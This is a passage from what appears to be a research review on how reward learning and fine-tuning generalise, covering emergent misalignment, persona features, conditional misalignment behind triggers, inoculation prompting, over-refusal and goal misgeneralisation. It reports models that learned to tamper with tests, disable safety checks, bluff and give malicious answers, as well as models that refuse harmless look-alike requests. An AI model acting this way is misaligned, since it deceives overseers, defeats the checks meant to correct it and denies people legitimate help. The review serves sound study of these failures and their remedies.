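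The weak point is the assumption that the agent represents basic value. An ordinary temporal-difference learner has no way to discount a signal. De Font-Reaulx notes that a learner that stores its values in a table converges to the right estimates if the signal is correct on average, but fails if the signal is systematically misleading. If a sugary snack always gives a signal of 10 but has a basic value of 2, the learner's estimate goes to 10. So an agent that treats reward as evidence may have good reason not to tamper with it, but training an agent on rewards doesn't by itself make it treat reward that way. Basic value is also hard to test for, because de Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in the mind and not by anything in the world.

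### When the reward function mistakes means for ends

All these accounts take the reward as given, but developers often have to learn it from people's choices. Those choices reflect what people expect to happen later as well as what they enjoy now. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. If she eats them for her health but an assistant concludes that she likes the taste, it will keep cooking vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

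They prove that even a slight confusion of this kind can be disastrous, using a world with three states. In the common state, the reward is 0, and an attempt to move to the instrumental goal succeeds with a small probability ε. At the instrumental goal, the reward is −1 per step, and the agent can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. The aim is to maximise the average reward per step. With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, an agent that always moves on averages 0.97, while an agent that stays at the instrumental goal averages −1, the worst possible result.

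The instrumental goal's long-run value is almost as high as the terminal goal's, because the big reward is only one step away. The last column of the table shows a faulty reward function that is 97% true reward and 3% long-run value. Values are relative to the common state.

| State | True reward | Long-run value | Faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 1.94 |
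| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.97 |

The faulty function still ranks the terminal goal far above everything else. But the agent can collect 1.94 on every step by staying at the instrumental goal, whereas always moving on earns only about 1.00 per step because the agent spends so much time waiting. An agent that maximises the faulty reward therefore stays put, and its true reward averages −1. With these numbers, the agent starts staying put once the share of long-run value passes about 2%. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed share, however small, the agent will stay put if M is large enough and ε small enough.

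A common way of learning rewards can learn value in place of reward. People compare two short clips of behaviour, and the method fits a reward function on the assumption that they prefer the clip with more reward in it. Suppose they instead judge a clip by its rewards plus the long-run value of the state it ends in, the same form as a bootstrapped target. If two clips start in the same state and last one step, ending in x and y, the choice depends on V(x) − V(y). The method fits that difference as a difference in reward, so with enough comparisons linking all the states, the fitted reward equals the value function up to a constant. In the three-state world with ε = 0.01, this leads to the worst possible policy whenever M is above about 1.01. With longer clips, the fitted reward is a mixture of reward and value.

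The proofs about severe misalignment cover only this small world, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real reward functions. They suggest the danger arises when the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and promising but unrewarding ones are easy to revisit. Their best example comes from 2018 experiments by Ibarz and colleagues on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward function rewarded reaching the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

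In 1999, Ng and colleagues showed how designers who write rewards by hand can reward progress without changing which policies are best. The agent gets a bonus for entering a promising state and a matching penalty for leaving it, so it can't gain extra reward by going in circles. Applying this to a learned reward function requires knowing which part of it is value, and people's choices leave that unclear.

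The theorems assume an agent that maximises the reward it is given, but Turner argues that a trained agent need not do that. An agent that had learned to climb past the top rung before the faulty reward took effect might keep climbing. But this offers little protection here, because the agent could easily try standing still. Doing so earns reward on every step, so policy-gradient training would strengthen the behaviour until the reward was no longer higher than expected.

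## Spread in language models: from narrow training to broad behaviour

Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general language model into an assistant or a specialist, covers only a small part of what people will later type. It mostly teaches the model a policy rather than value estimates, but the model's tendency to write certain things still carries over from one prompt to another. Since 2025, researchers have found it carrying over surprisingly far. For example, one model trained to give bad advice about cars later suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money.

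### One training step, seen from another prompt

Suppose a model takes one small training step that makes token y likelier after prompt x. In 2025 Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland published a formula for how this changes the model's probabilities after any other prompt, x′:

change in log π(·|x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

Here η is the step size. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls the three factors the prediction gap (G), similarity (K) and normalisation (A). *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on over-refusal, explains that K is the empirical neural tangent kernel of the model's scores. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

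The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. In this example, the vocabulary has three tokens and the training step is on "yes". The prediction gap is the model's probabilities at x, with 1 subtracted from the trained token's probability. With the sign reversed, it pushes "yes" up by 1 minus its probability and pushes every other token down by that token's own probability. Similarity then carries these pushes over to the scores at x′, scaled by 0.6 in the table, where the step size is 0.5. Finally, normalisation subtracts the same amount from every log-probability so that the probabilities at x′ still add up to one.

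| | yes | no | maybe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at x | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Prediction gap, sign reversed | +0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Change in score at x′ | +0.24 | −0.15 | −0.09 |
| Probability at x′ before | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Probability at x′ after | 14% | 56% | 30% |

This is the update rule αδK(x, s) again, with the prediction gap in place of the prediction error. The main difference is that K is now a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, instead of the single number used in value learning. Training on "yes" after one prompt can therefore also make "sure" more likely after another.

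Real answers have many tokens, and each token changes the context for the next one. A full calculation would have to add up the effects of every position on every other, so *Discern Truth from Falsehood* analyses only the first token of each answer.

### The same step with a reward

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derived the version for reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer and receives a reward r for the whole of it, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. Each token in the answer then contributes the same three factors, multiplied by r. For any context c, the change in log π(·|c) is approximately

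η × the average over sampled answers of Σ r A(c) K(c, cₗ) dₗ

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer, cₗ is the context before token l, and dₗ is the prediction gap there with its sign reversed. Supervised fine-tuning is the special case in which the answers come from a dataset and every r is 1. Experiments with supervised training are therefore relevant to reinforcement learning, though the two differ in where the answers come from.

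A negative reward reverses the pushes, which can also make an unpenalised token less likely. Suppose the probabilities are 2% for "yes", 70% for "no" and 28% for "maybe", and a step of size 1 penalises "yes", with a similarity weight of 1. The score for "yes" falls by 0.98, while the scores for "no" and "maybe" rise by 0.7 and 0.28, in proportion to their probabilities. "No" goes from 70% to 79%, but "maybe" drops to 21% even though its score rose. Ren calls this the squeezing effect.

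### Rewarded tokens become likelier almost everywhere

The last layer of a language model computes the scores as Wφ(c), where φ(c) is a list of features for the context and W is a table of weights with one row per token. Tomihari uses this formula to split the kernel into two parts. The representation part is the feature overlap φ(c)·φ(cₗ) and comes from changes to W. The gradient part comes from changes to all the layers below.

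The representation part distinguishes between contexts only if their features differ, and Tomihari found that these features often point in similar directions. Across 500 prompts, the cosine similarity between two prompts' features averaged 0.606 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.656 in Qwen2.5-3B. (Unrelated directions give 0.) The lowest values were 0.247 and 0.042, so no pair had a negative similarity.

If no overlap is negative, a rewarded token gains more log-probability than any other token, whatever the context. This is because only the rewarded token gets a positive push in dₗ. Multiplying all the pushes by a positive overlap doesn't change which is largest, and neither does normalisation, which subtracts the same number from each. For example, if a model is rewarded for an answer about France that contains "Paris", the representation part of the update also favours "Paris" in the middle of a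 recipe.

This result is weaker than it sounds. A token with a probability of one in a million can gain 10% and still almost never appear. The proof depends on every context, including those partway through an answer, but the measurements cover only prompts. In GRPO, the advantages within a group add up to zero, so the updates largely cancel for a word that every answer uses similarly. Most importantly, the proof covers only the representation part. Tomihari argues that the gradient part has to supply the finer distinctions between contexts. A model that put "Paris" into recipes during training would soon lose reward for it.

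Tomihari also trained Pythia-2.8B with GRPO. The entropy of the first token fell in every epoch, and sampled answers became more alike in both meaning and style. This fits the theory but is poor evidence for spread, because reinforcing the answers a model already gives most often would make it more confident on the training prompts even if nothing carried over from one prompt to another.

How far the effects reach also depends on who wrote the answers. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, taught an image-reading model to reassemble pictures cut into nine pieces, which it couldn't do at all beforehand. They then tested a skill the model already had, finding an object in a picture from a description. The table gives their results for the 3-billion-parameter model.

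| Training | Steps | Puzzles solved | Score on the old skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 88.8 |
| GRPO | 27,360 | 66% | 88.4 |
| Supervised, answers only | 200 | 53% | 6.1 |
| Supervised, reasoning written by GPT-4o | 4,100 | 70% | 74.2 |
| Supervised, correct answers saved from the GRPO run | 2,670 | 70% | 84.6 |

In the last row, supervised training on text the model itself had produced did far less damage, so most of the difference came from the data, not the algorithm. The kernel between the new task and old knowledge was much larger for bare answers than for answers with reasoning. The prediction gap probably matters too, because tokens the model already assigns high probability produce smaller updates.

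### When the starting kernel is enough

For a single small step, the formula holds with the model's current kernel. Predicting the result of a whole training run from the initial kernel is much harder. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) define two conditions for making this prediction. Each step must change the outputs by about as much as predicted from the gradients, and the gradients must stay about the same as before training.

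The researchers tested this on 14 language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. The starting kernel did well only when they phrased the task as filling a natural gap in a text, for example by adding "It was" and having the model fill in "great" or "terrible". In those cases training often behaved like kernel learning, plausibly because the pretrained model is already close to filling such a gap correctly and doesn't have to change much.

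Adam, the usual optimiser, roughly follows the sign of each gradient entry early in training and ignores its size. This gives the kernel ∇f(x)·sign(∇f(x′)) for the effect at x of training on x′, which isn't symmetric. If the gradients at two prompts are (3, 1) and (1, −2), a step that raises the output at the second prompt also raises it at the first, with a weight of 3 − 1 = 2, but a step that raises the output at the first lowers it at the second, with a weight of 1 − 2 = −1. Malladi and colleagues also cite a proof that when batches are large, no kernel describes Adam in general, including late in training.

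Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, make fine-tuning closer to linear by penalising distance from the starting parameters. With a penalty of strength λ, their bound on how far the parameters can move by training time t is proportional to (1 − e^(−λt))/λ. With λ = 0.1, that factor never exceeds 10, whereas without a penalty the bound grows in proportion to t. Too strong a penalty stops the model from learning the task. The theorems assume a squared loss, which isn't the usual loss for language models.

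Some researchers already use the kernel in practice. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) uses it to pick helpful training examples from other fields, and *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) checks for near-linear behaviour on LLaMA-3-8B. All of this concerns supervised fine-tuning. The kernel has much longer to change during a reinforcement learning run of 27,360 steps, and it would be rash to assume that it stays constant.

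### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known case of far-reaching spread, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws nobody had asked for. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code did not, nor did models trained on the same flawed code when the request gave an educational reason for it. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment and published their work in Nature in January 2026.

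Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it in many fields besides code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. They then asked each model 44 unrelated questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical. In every field, models trained on wrong answers became misaligned, while models trained on right answers did not. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment on average than absurd advice, such as telling people never to see a doctor.

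When the training data mixed good and bad answers, 25% bad answers were enough to cause mild misalignment for health advice, and 75% for code.

The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained copies of o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers in coding, health, law or car maintenance. As training went on, the models became more misaligned but also less coherent, so the researchers used the latest version of each that gave incoherent answers less than 5% of the time. A reward is only a number and can't teach a model what a villain sounds like, so the model must have learned most of that earlier.

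The starting model mattered more under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning. A version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version, but supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4o had not produced such a difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning depends more on the model's initial behaviour because it can only reinforce answers the model already gives.

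However, when the same team fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed answers written by people, including vulnerable code from real projects, misalignment stayed below 1% as long as the model remained coherent. Deliberately wrong answers written by a language model may be unusually likely to cause misalignment.

### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

Many developers have accidentally rewarded cheating. This is called reward hacking when a model earns the reward through a flaw in how it is calculated. Wang and colleagues studied a model in the o3-mini family that had learned, during reinforcement learning on programming tasks, to tamper with the tests that checked its work. By the end of training, it attempted this about 80% of the time. A counterpart trained on the same kinds of task with a stricter grader almost never did.

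The cheating model scored 0% on the 44 questions, but it had become more deceptive in other ways. It was more likely to answer confidently when a question required a tool it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal such as running faster. GPT-4o showed the same increases after supervised fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of cheating, and it also invented more facts about events it couldn't have known about.

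So the spread was narrower than in the bad-advice experiments. It reached behaviour that resembles cheating, such as bluffing and switching off a check, but not open malice. This roughly fits the idea that spread depends on similarity, but "resembles" is a judgement made after seeing the results, so a proper test has to measure similarity inside the model.

### Does measured similarity predict what transfers?

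If the kernel account is right, the training examples whose gradients line up best with the gradients of harmful answers should contribute most to producing such answers. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tested this on two models already misaligned by training on insecure code. They collected harmful answers that each model gave to questions unrelated to code. They then calculated how well the gradient of each of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure examples lined up with those of the harmful answers.

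In Mistral, a randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time. In Qwen the figure was 60.4%, where chance would give 50%, so the connection is real in both models but weak in Qwen. Both models had already trained on the insecure examples and not on the secure ones, which could separate the two sets' gradients for reasons unrelated to harmful answers, so these figures don't show that the gradients would have worked as a warning before the training.

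Stronger evidence comes from using gradients to choose which training data to remove. Reddy and colleagues took Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples, and removed the 20% whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers. For comparison, they separately removed the 20% that a language model judged least safe to read. They trained small models on each remaining set, then attacked them by adding an optimised string of characters to harmful requests. The table shows how often the attack worked.

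| Model | All the data | Filtered by a judge | Filtered by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The gradients came from a different, smaller model, so this similarity carried over between models to some extent. A 2024 experiment that Reddy and colleagues describe went in the opposite direction. Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson picked 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. Fine-tuning on them raised the success rate of attacks to over 70%, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. Many of the chosen examples were lists or mathematics questions, which a reader would be unlikely to flag as harmful.

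These results show that gradient similarity can find data that weakens safety in general. Predicting which behaviour will appear after a particular narrow training set is the harder part of explaining emergent misalignment, and the results don't show that gradient similarity can do this.

Similarity should also explain why training on flawed code is harmless when the request gives an educational reason. The kernel compares whole contexts, including prompts, so identical answers to different prompts can produce different updates. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) compared the gradients from requests with and without such a reason and found them often unrelated or opposed. The model clearly distinguishes the two kinds of request, but the opposed gradients don't necessarily mean that training on one undoes the other, because Giordani subtracted an average gradient before comparing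 them. For example, the gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, but subtracting their average, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads a prompt, instead of gradients. For each test question, they measured how much its activations before fine-tuning overlapped with those of the training prompts. They then checked whether fine-tuning shifted both sets of activations in similar directions. In a 64-layer model, the overlap explained about 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were at layer 32, and about 26% at the last layer. Overlap with random directions explained less than 5% at either layer.

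This is the closest anyone has come to seeing similarity-weighted spread in these models. But the evidence is about shifts in activations, which don't necessarily make answers harmful. The team could also predict 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in how harmful the answers became, using only activations from before the fine-tuning. But that prediction didn't use the training prompts, so it shows only that some questions are more vulnerable than others, which could have many causes.

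How far misbehaviour spreads may depend less on similarity to the training data than on how well the model has learned the task in general. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained a model on artificial tasks that each appeared in five domains, then taught it to misbehave in one domain. The misbehaviour spread more to the other domains when the model had learned the task well. Such a model probably uses the same parameters for the task in every domain, so the kernel between domains is large.

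### Learned characters

Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment through personas. A model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its pretraining text, including nasty ones. A nasty character is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice, so strengthening that character improves the model's predictions on all the examples of bad advice at once. The character's other habits then appear in answers to unrelated questions.

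The researchers looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, which broke GPT-4o's activations down into 2.1 million directions. They ranked the directions by how much fine-tuning on wrong answers had strengthened them. One direction, which they call the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. Its strength also separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones. Characters such as a "bad boy persona" also appeared by name in the written reasoning of some models trained with reinforcement learning.

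Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar directions in four open-weight models. Adding a single direction made an aligned model misbehave up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these directions and kept finding stories about villains and domination. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on different harmful data and found that three of the five most important attention heads were in the same place in every model.

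There is strong evidence that these directions affect behaviour, since adding or removing them changes what the model does. It is less clear that personas and similarity are competing explanations. A direction active in both bad code and villainous speech is a shared feature, and shared features raise the similarity weight. The persona describes what the two contexts have in common, which helps explain the amount of carry-over described by the kernel.

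Wang and colleagues tried to reverse the misalignment that insecure code had caused in a GPT-4o model by training it on a small amount of good data. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. The same number of training steps on correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing it to 0.5%, but the model trained this way remained more likely to write insecure code.

Feature overlap reproduces this pattern. Suppose a model's tendency to misbehave in a field is the sum of a weight shared by all fields and a weight for that field alone. Training on insecure code adds 1 to the shared weight and 1 to the coding weight, so the tendency rises by 2 in coding and by 1 everywhere else. Training on good health advice then subtracts 1 from the shared weight and 1 from the health weight. The tendency returns to its original level on unrelated questions but remains 1 above it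 in coding. Training on good code instead would have lowered both the shared weight and the coding weight.

The evidence fits less well with the idea that a model simply switches from one character to another. Different training sets produced different mixtures of misbehaviour. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about control or privacy violations, while those trained on bad advice gave more harmful advice. The toxic direction also grew stronger when only 5% of the data was bad, well before any misaligned answers appeared in the tests. This suggests a gradual change that affects what the model writes only once it is large enough.

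### Why the lesson doesn't stay narrow

A model could in principle learn to write bad code and change nothing else. Both Reddy and colleagues and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues discuss work by Soligo and colleagues indicating that this narrow solution is harder to reach and less stable than general misalignment. A kernel learner would have the same difficulty. In the example of the two corridors, the learner quickly raised the average of C and F but took much longer to separate them, even with regular feedback on both. A training set of insecure code has no feedback on other subjects, so nothing in it corrects the spread.

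Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to find the narrow solution by changing how the learning rate rose and fell during training on risky financial advice. None of the schedules helped much. On a test of more than 200 questions, no run both learned its training data better than another run and scored more than about 5 points out of 100 safer. This is unsurprising on a kernel account, because changing the pace of the updates doesn't change which contexts the network treats as alike.

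Giordani prefers a different explanation, in which fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training and the original model's behaviour returns. One example is a sentence in which a model imagines killing people who are dangerous to it. The ordinary assistant model gives this sentence a low probability, while the misaligned model and the original pretrained model both give it a much higher one. Erosion would also be a kind of spread, much as training at B lowered the estimate for A when an agent learned about the two in turn.

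Erosion of safety training can't be the whole cause. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. That version had still learned to be a helpful assistant, so bad data could have eroded something broader than refusal. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compared the harmlessness of misaligned models' answers with that of their pretrained originals, question by question. The average correlation on their two larger question sets was 0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. If the original model's behaviour is returning, it explains only a small part of which questions get harmful answers.

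## Ways to widen, narrow or redirect the spread

Changing the pace of training did little to stop bad financial advice from spreading, but a designer can change other parts of the update, such as the similarity weight between two prompts or the size of the prediction gap, as well as the training situations and the content of the answers. The methods in this section try to keep a particular lesson away from some situations or carry it to others, whereas wider tiles, distillation and churn penalties affect spread more or less everywhere.

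### Pushing look-alike prompts apart

A language model that has learned to refuse harmful requests often refuses harmless ones that sound like them, such as "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* traces this over-refusal to the kernel. The researchers measured similarity weights among 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. The weights between harmful prompts and look-alikes were high and stayed roughly constant during safety training, so refusals kept carrying over to the look-alikes. Early in training, the probability of a refusal reached about 10% even for a request to describe how hurricanes form.

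Suppose a model has a 12% chance of refusing a harmful prompt and the same chance of refusing its look-alike. Training then raises the refusal score for the harmful prompt by 5, which raises the chance that the model refuses it to 95%. With a similarity weight of 0.8, the score for the look-alike rises by 4, and the model has an 88% chance of refusing it. With a weight of 0.2, the score rises by 1 and the chance is 27%.

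Adding look-alikes with helpful answers to the training data gives the model feedback on both kinds of prompt, but the weight between them stays high, so they separate slowly, like squares C and F on either side of the wall. Contrastive refinement is meant to lower that weight before safety training starts. The researchers trained the model to give a group of 500 harmful prompts and a group of 250 look-alikes different activations at a middle layer, emphasizing the pairs that were hardest for it to tell apart. They froze all the later layers during this stage. Then they ran ordinary safety training with 20,000 everyday instructions and 1,000 refusals of other harmful prompts.

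The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. OR-Bench and PHTest are sets of harmless look-alikes that were not used in training. The last column shows how often a language model judge preferred the model's answers to those of the model with ordinary safety training, so 50 means equal quality.

| Method | OR-Bench answered | PHTest answered | Safe on harmful prompts | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
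| Ordinary safety training | 34% | 80% | 95% | 50.0 |
| Look-alikes added to the data | 53% | 83% | 95% | 49.9 |
| Refusal direction edited in the activations | 71% | 89% | 93% | 35.7 |
| Contrastive refinement | 71% | 91% | 94% | 45.8 |

The weight between harmful prompts and look-alikes fell substantially after the contrastive stage, while the other weights changed only slightly. This measurement matters because the accompanying proof shows only that making the activations less similar lowers an upper limit on the kernel, and that limit can fall without the kernel falling.

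The method made the 7B model's answers worse, and LLaMA-3-8B lost some knowledge, dropping from 56% to 51% on one set of science questions and from 45% to 39% on another. The method also works only on a confusion that someone has already noticed, because the designer has to supply examples of both groups.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Sometimes training answers contain behaviour the designer doesn't want but would be expensive to replace. Inoculation prompting keeps the answers and changes the training prompts to ask for that behaviour. The designer removes the request when people use the model. Two teams developed the idea at about the same time and published it under the same title.

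Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained this way normally picks up both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered unrelated questions in English, but still often in capitals. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code, on cheating on tests, and even on odd but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow task. A prompt that resembled an effective one but didn't mention the flaw in the code did not reduce misalignment.

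Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in their own *Inoculation Prompting*, propose a simple formula for what happens. Let T* be how strongly the training answers show a trait, and let Tₛ be how strongly the untrained model shows it when the inoculation prompt asks for it. After training with that prompt, the trait changes under ordinary prompts by

k × (T* − Tₛ)

This has the same form as a kernel update. The factor k is the share of the change that carries over from the inoculation prompt to ordinary prompts, and the bracket is an error. Suppose a model scores 20 out of 100 for brevity on ordinary prompts and the training answers score 90. Ordinary training raises the model's score to 90. If the untrained model already scores 80 with an inoculation prompt and k is 1, training with that prompt adds only 10, so the model scores 30 on ordinary prompts. If it already scores 100 with the inoculation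 prompt, training lowers its score on ordinary prompts to 10. Wichers and colleagues saw one such overshoot.

They estimated k from 32 comparisons on GPT-4.1 mini and found it consistently close to 1. So in that experiment, inoculation worked by shrinking the error rather than by lowering the similarity between training and use. But the prompts differed by only a word or two ("Write a brief response"), so a high k is unsurprising.

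The formula also implies that if a prompt brings out more of the behaviour before training, it should suppress more of it afterwards. That held in four of the five cases tested, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The exception was Qwen 2 7B, which Wichers and colleagues trained on programming answers that all cheated by hard-coding the result the visible test expected. None of the inoculation prompts made the untrained model cheat, so Tₛ was no higher than usual and the error didn't shrink. The prompts still helped, and with two of the four, the trained model did better than it had before training. Either the model learned to follow the instruction during training, or the cheating remained specific to the prompt that asked for it, which would mean a low k.

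Inoculation can fail in several ways:

- **Related traits.** When the training answers were both playful and empathetic, asking for playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic too.
- **Wording.** Asking a model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced its later tendency to agree with wrong answers. Asking it to "respond" as if it was correct worked much less well.
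- **Longer training.** In preliminary experiments, the benefit seemed to shrink as training continued.
- **Misuse.** Two of the six models tested became more willing to misbehave when a prompt asked them to.

### Misalignment behind a trigger

If a lesson stays attached to its training prompt, similar prompts should bring it back. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested this for inoculation and two other common remedies: mixing bad data with good data, and training on good data afterwards. All three largely removed misalignment on the usual test questions, but some of it returned when the prompts resembled the training data.

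The mixing test combined insecure code with helpful chat answers. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. With a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to format its answers as a Python string, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22% when only a fifth of the data was insecure code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip.

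The earlier example of feature overlap, with one weight shared by all fields and another for coding alone, predicts this kind of result. If all the training data is insecure code with a target of 1, both weights rise to 0.5, so the tendency to misbehave is 0.5 on ordinary questions and 1 on coding ones. Adding good chat answers with a target of 0 moves the shared weight to 0 and the coding weight to 1, so the misbehaviour disappears from ordinary questions but stays at full strength in anything that looks like code.

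The experimental results are better than this arithmetic implies. When GPT-4o had trained only on insecure code, coding cues raised its rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65%, so mixing in good data probably reduced the triggered misbehaviour too. Training on good data afterwards worked even better. After 10,000 helpful answers, the rate under the coding prompt was 0.41%, which was about ten times the rate without the prompt but still low.

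Dubiński and colleagues also found misalignment in GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with an educational reason, although models trained this way had seemed unharmed in earlier work. When the test questions had a similar educational framing, 7.1% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned. GPT-4o showed no clear effect.

Inoculation can make a trained behavior depend on unexpected triggers. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset containing 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. When asked for its name in that format, a model trained on this data without inoculation said it was Hitler 31% of the time. Models trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never did so unless the instruction was present, when they nearly always did. In some training runs, the persona also returned with "When roleplaying, be funny!" and with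 "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the original instruction. The network apparently treated prompts with shared words as similar, even when their meanings differed. A second inoculation prompt had much narrower triggers, so the breadth of this effect may depend heavily on the prompt's wording.

Two changes made inoculation more reliable. The first was to train a model on answers it had written itself. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the exact inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. It gave none under prompts that were only similar. The second was to include reasoning in the training answers, such as an explanation that the user wants a wrong answer as part of a game. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate under the exact prompt fell from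 18.4% to 3.1%. But much of that drop also occurred when the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the empty markers around it, so the format may matter as well as the explanation.

Both changes bring the experiment closer to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers and usually reasons before giving them. That may help explain the 75% to 90% drop in emergent misalignment that Anthropic reported when it used inoculation in its reinforcement learning runs. But Anthropic tested those models without the inoculation prompt, and Dubiński and colleagues didn't run full reinforcement learning, so we still don't know how much conditional misalignment remains after reinforcement learning with inoculation.

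### Seeking out the situations where an agent fails

Inoculation assumes the designer knows which behaviour to suppress, but in goal misgeneralisation, the designer may not even know that the agent has learned the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes letting an adversary choose the training situations. This changes how often the agent gets corrected in each situation, without directly altering the kernel or the reward.

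The adversary looks for situations with high regret, which is the best possible return minus the return the agent gets. Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching the cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the corner in 99 of 100 mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner averages 0.99. Training never finds exactly the best policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best, it can produce this agent. If the cheese is somewhere else in 95% of the mazes the agent meets later, its average drops to 0.05.

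The first theorem generalises this example. If the situations that distinguish the two goals make up a share of training no larger than the tolerance at which training stops, some policy passes training and still pursues the wrong goal perfectly afterwards. Like the earlier lemma about ambiguous training, the theorem proves only that this can happen.

An adversary would give the corner-seeking agent only the odd mazes, where its regret is 1. By the second theorem, a policy whose regret on the worst possible mix of mazes is within 0.01 of the lowest achievable has a return within 0.01 of the best on every mix. The agent can see which maze it is in, so a perfect policy would have no regret in any of them. The lowest achievable regret on the worst mix is therefore zero, which means the policy's regret is at most 0.01 on that mix and no higher on any other.

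Using regret instead of low return matters because an adversary that looked for low returns could pick a maze where the cheese is walled off. Such a maze teaches the agent nothing, since every policy fails there. The best possible return is 0, the same as the agent's, so the regret is 0 and an adversary that looks for high regret has no reason to choose it.

In the grid-world tests, agents trained on randomly drawn mazes misgeneralised. Agents trained with existing regret-based methods misgeneralised less, and the more advanced methods did best. They still failed sometimes, because in practice the adversary has to search for high-regret mazes and the agent doesn't always reach the minimax policy.

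The guarantee requires that the designer can produce situations that separate the goals, and that the reward is right in those situations. Both conditions may be hard to meet outside a simulator. CoinRun's designers could have met them by moving the coin. Someone training a language model to be honest would need a reward that is right even when lies are hardest to spot, because the adversary would look for those cases. The theorem also covers only the mazes the adversary can choose from.

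### Training on reasons

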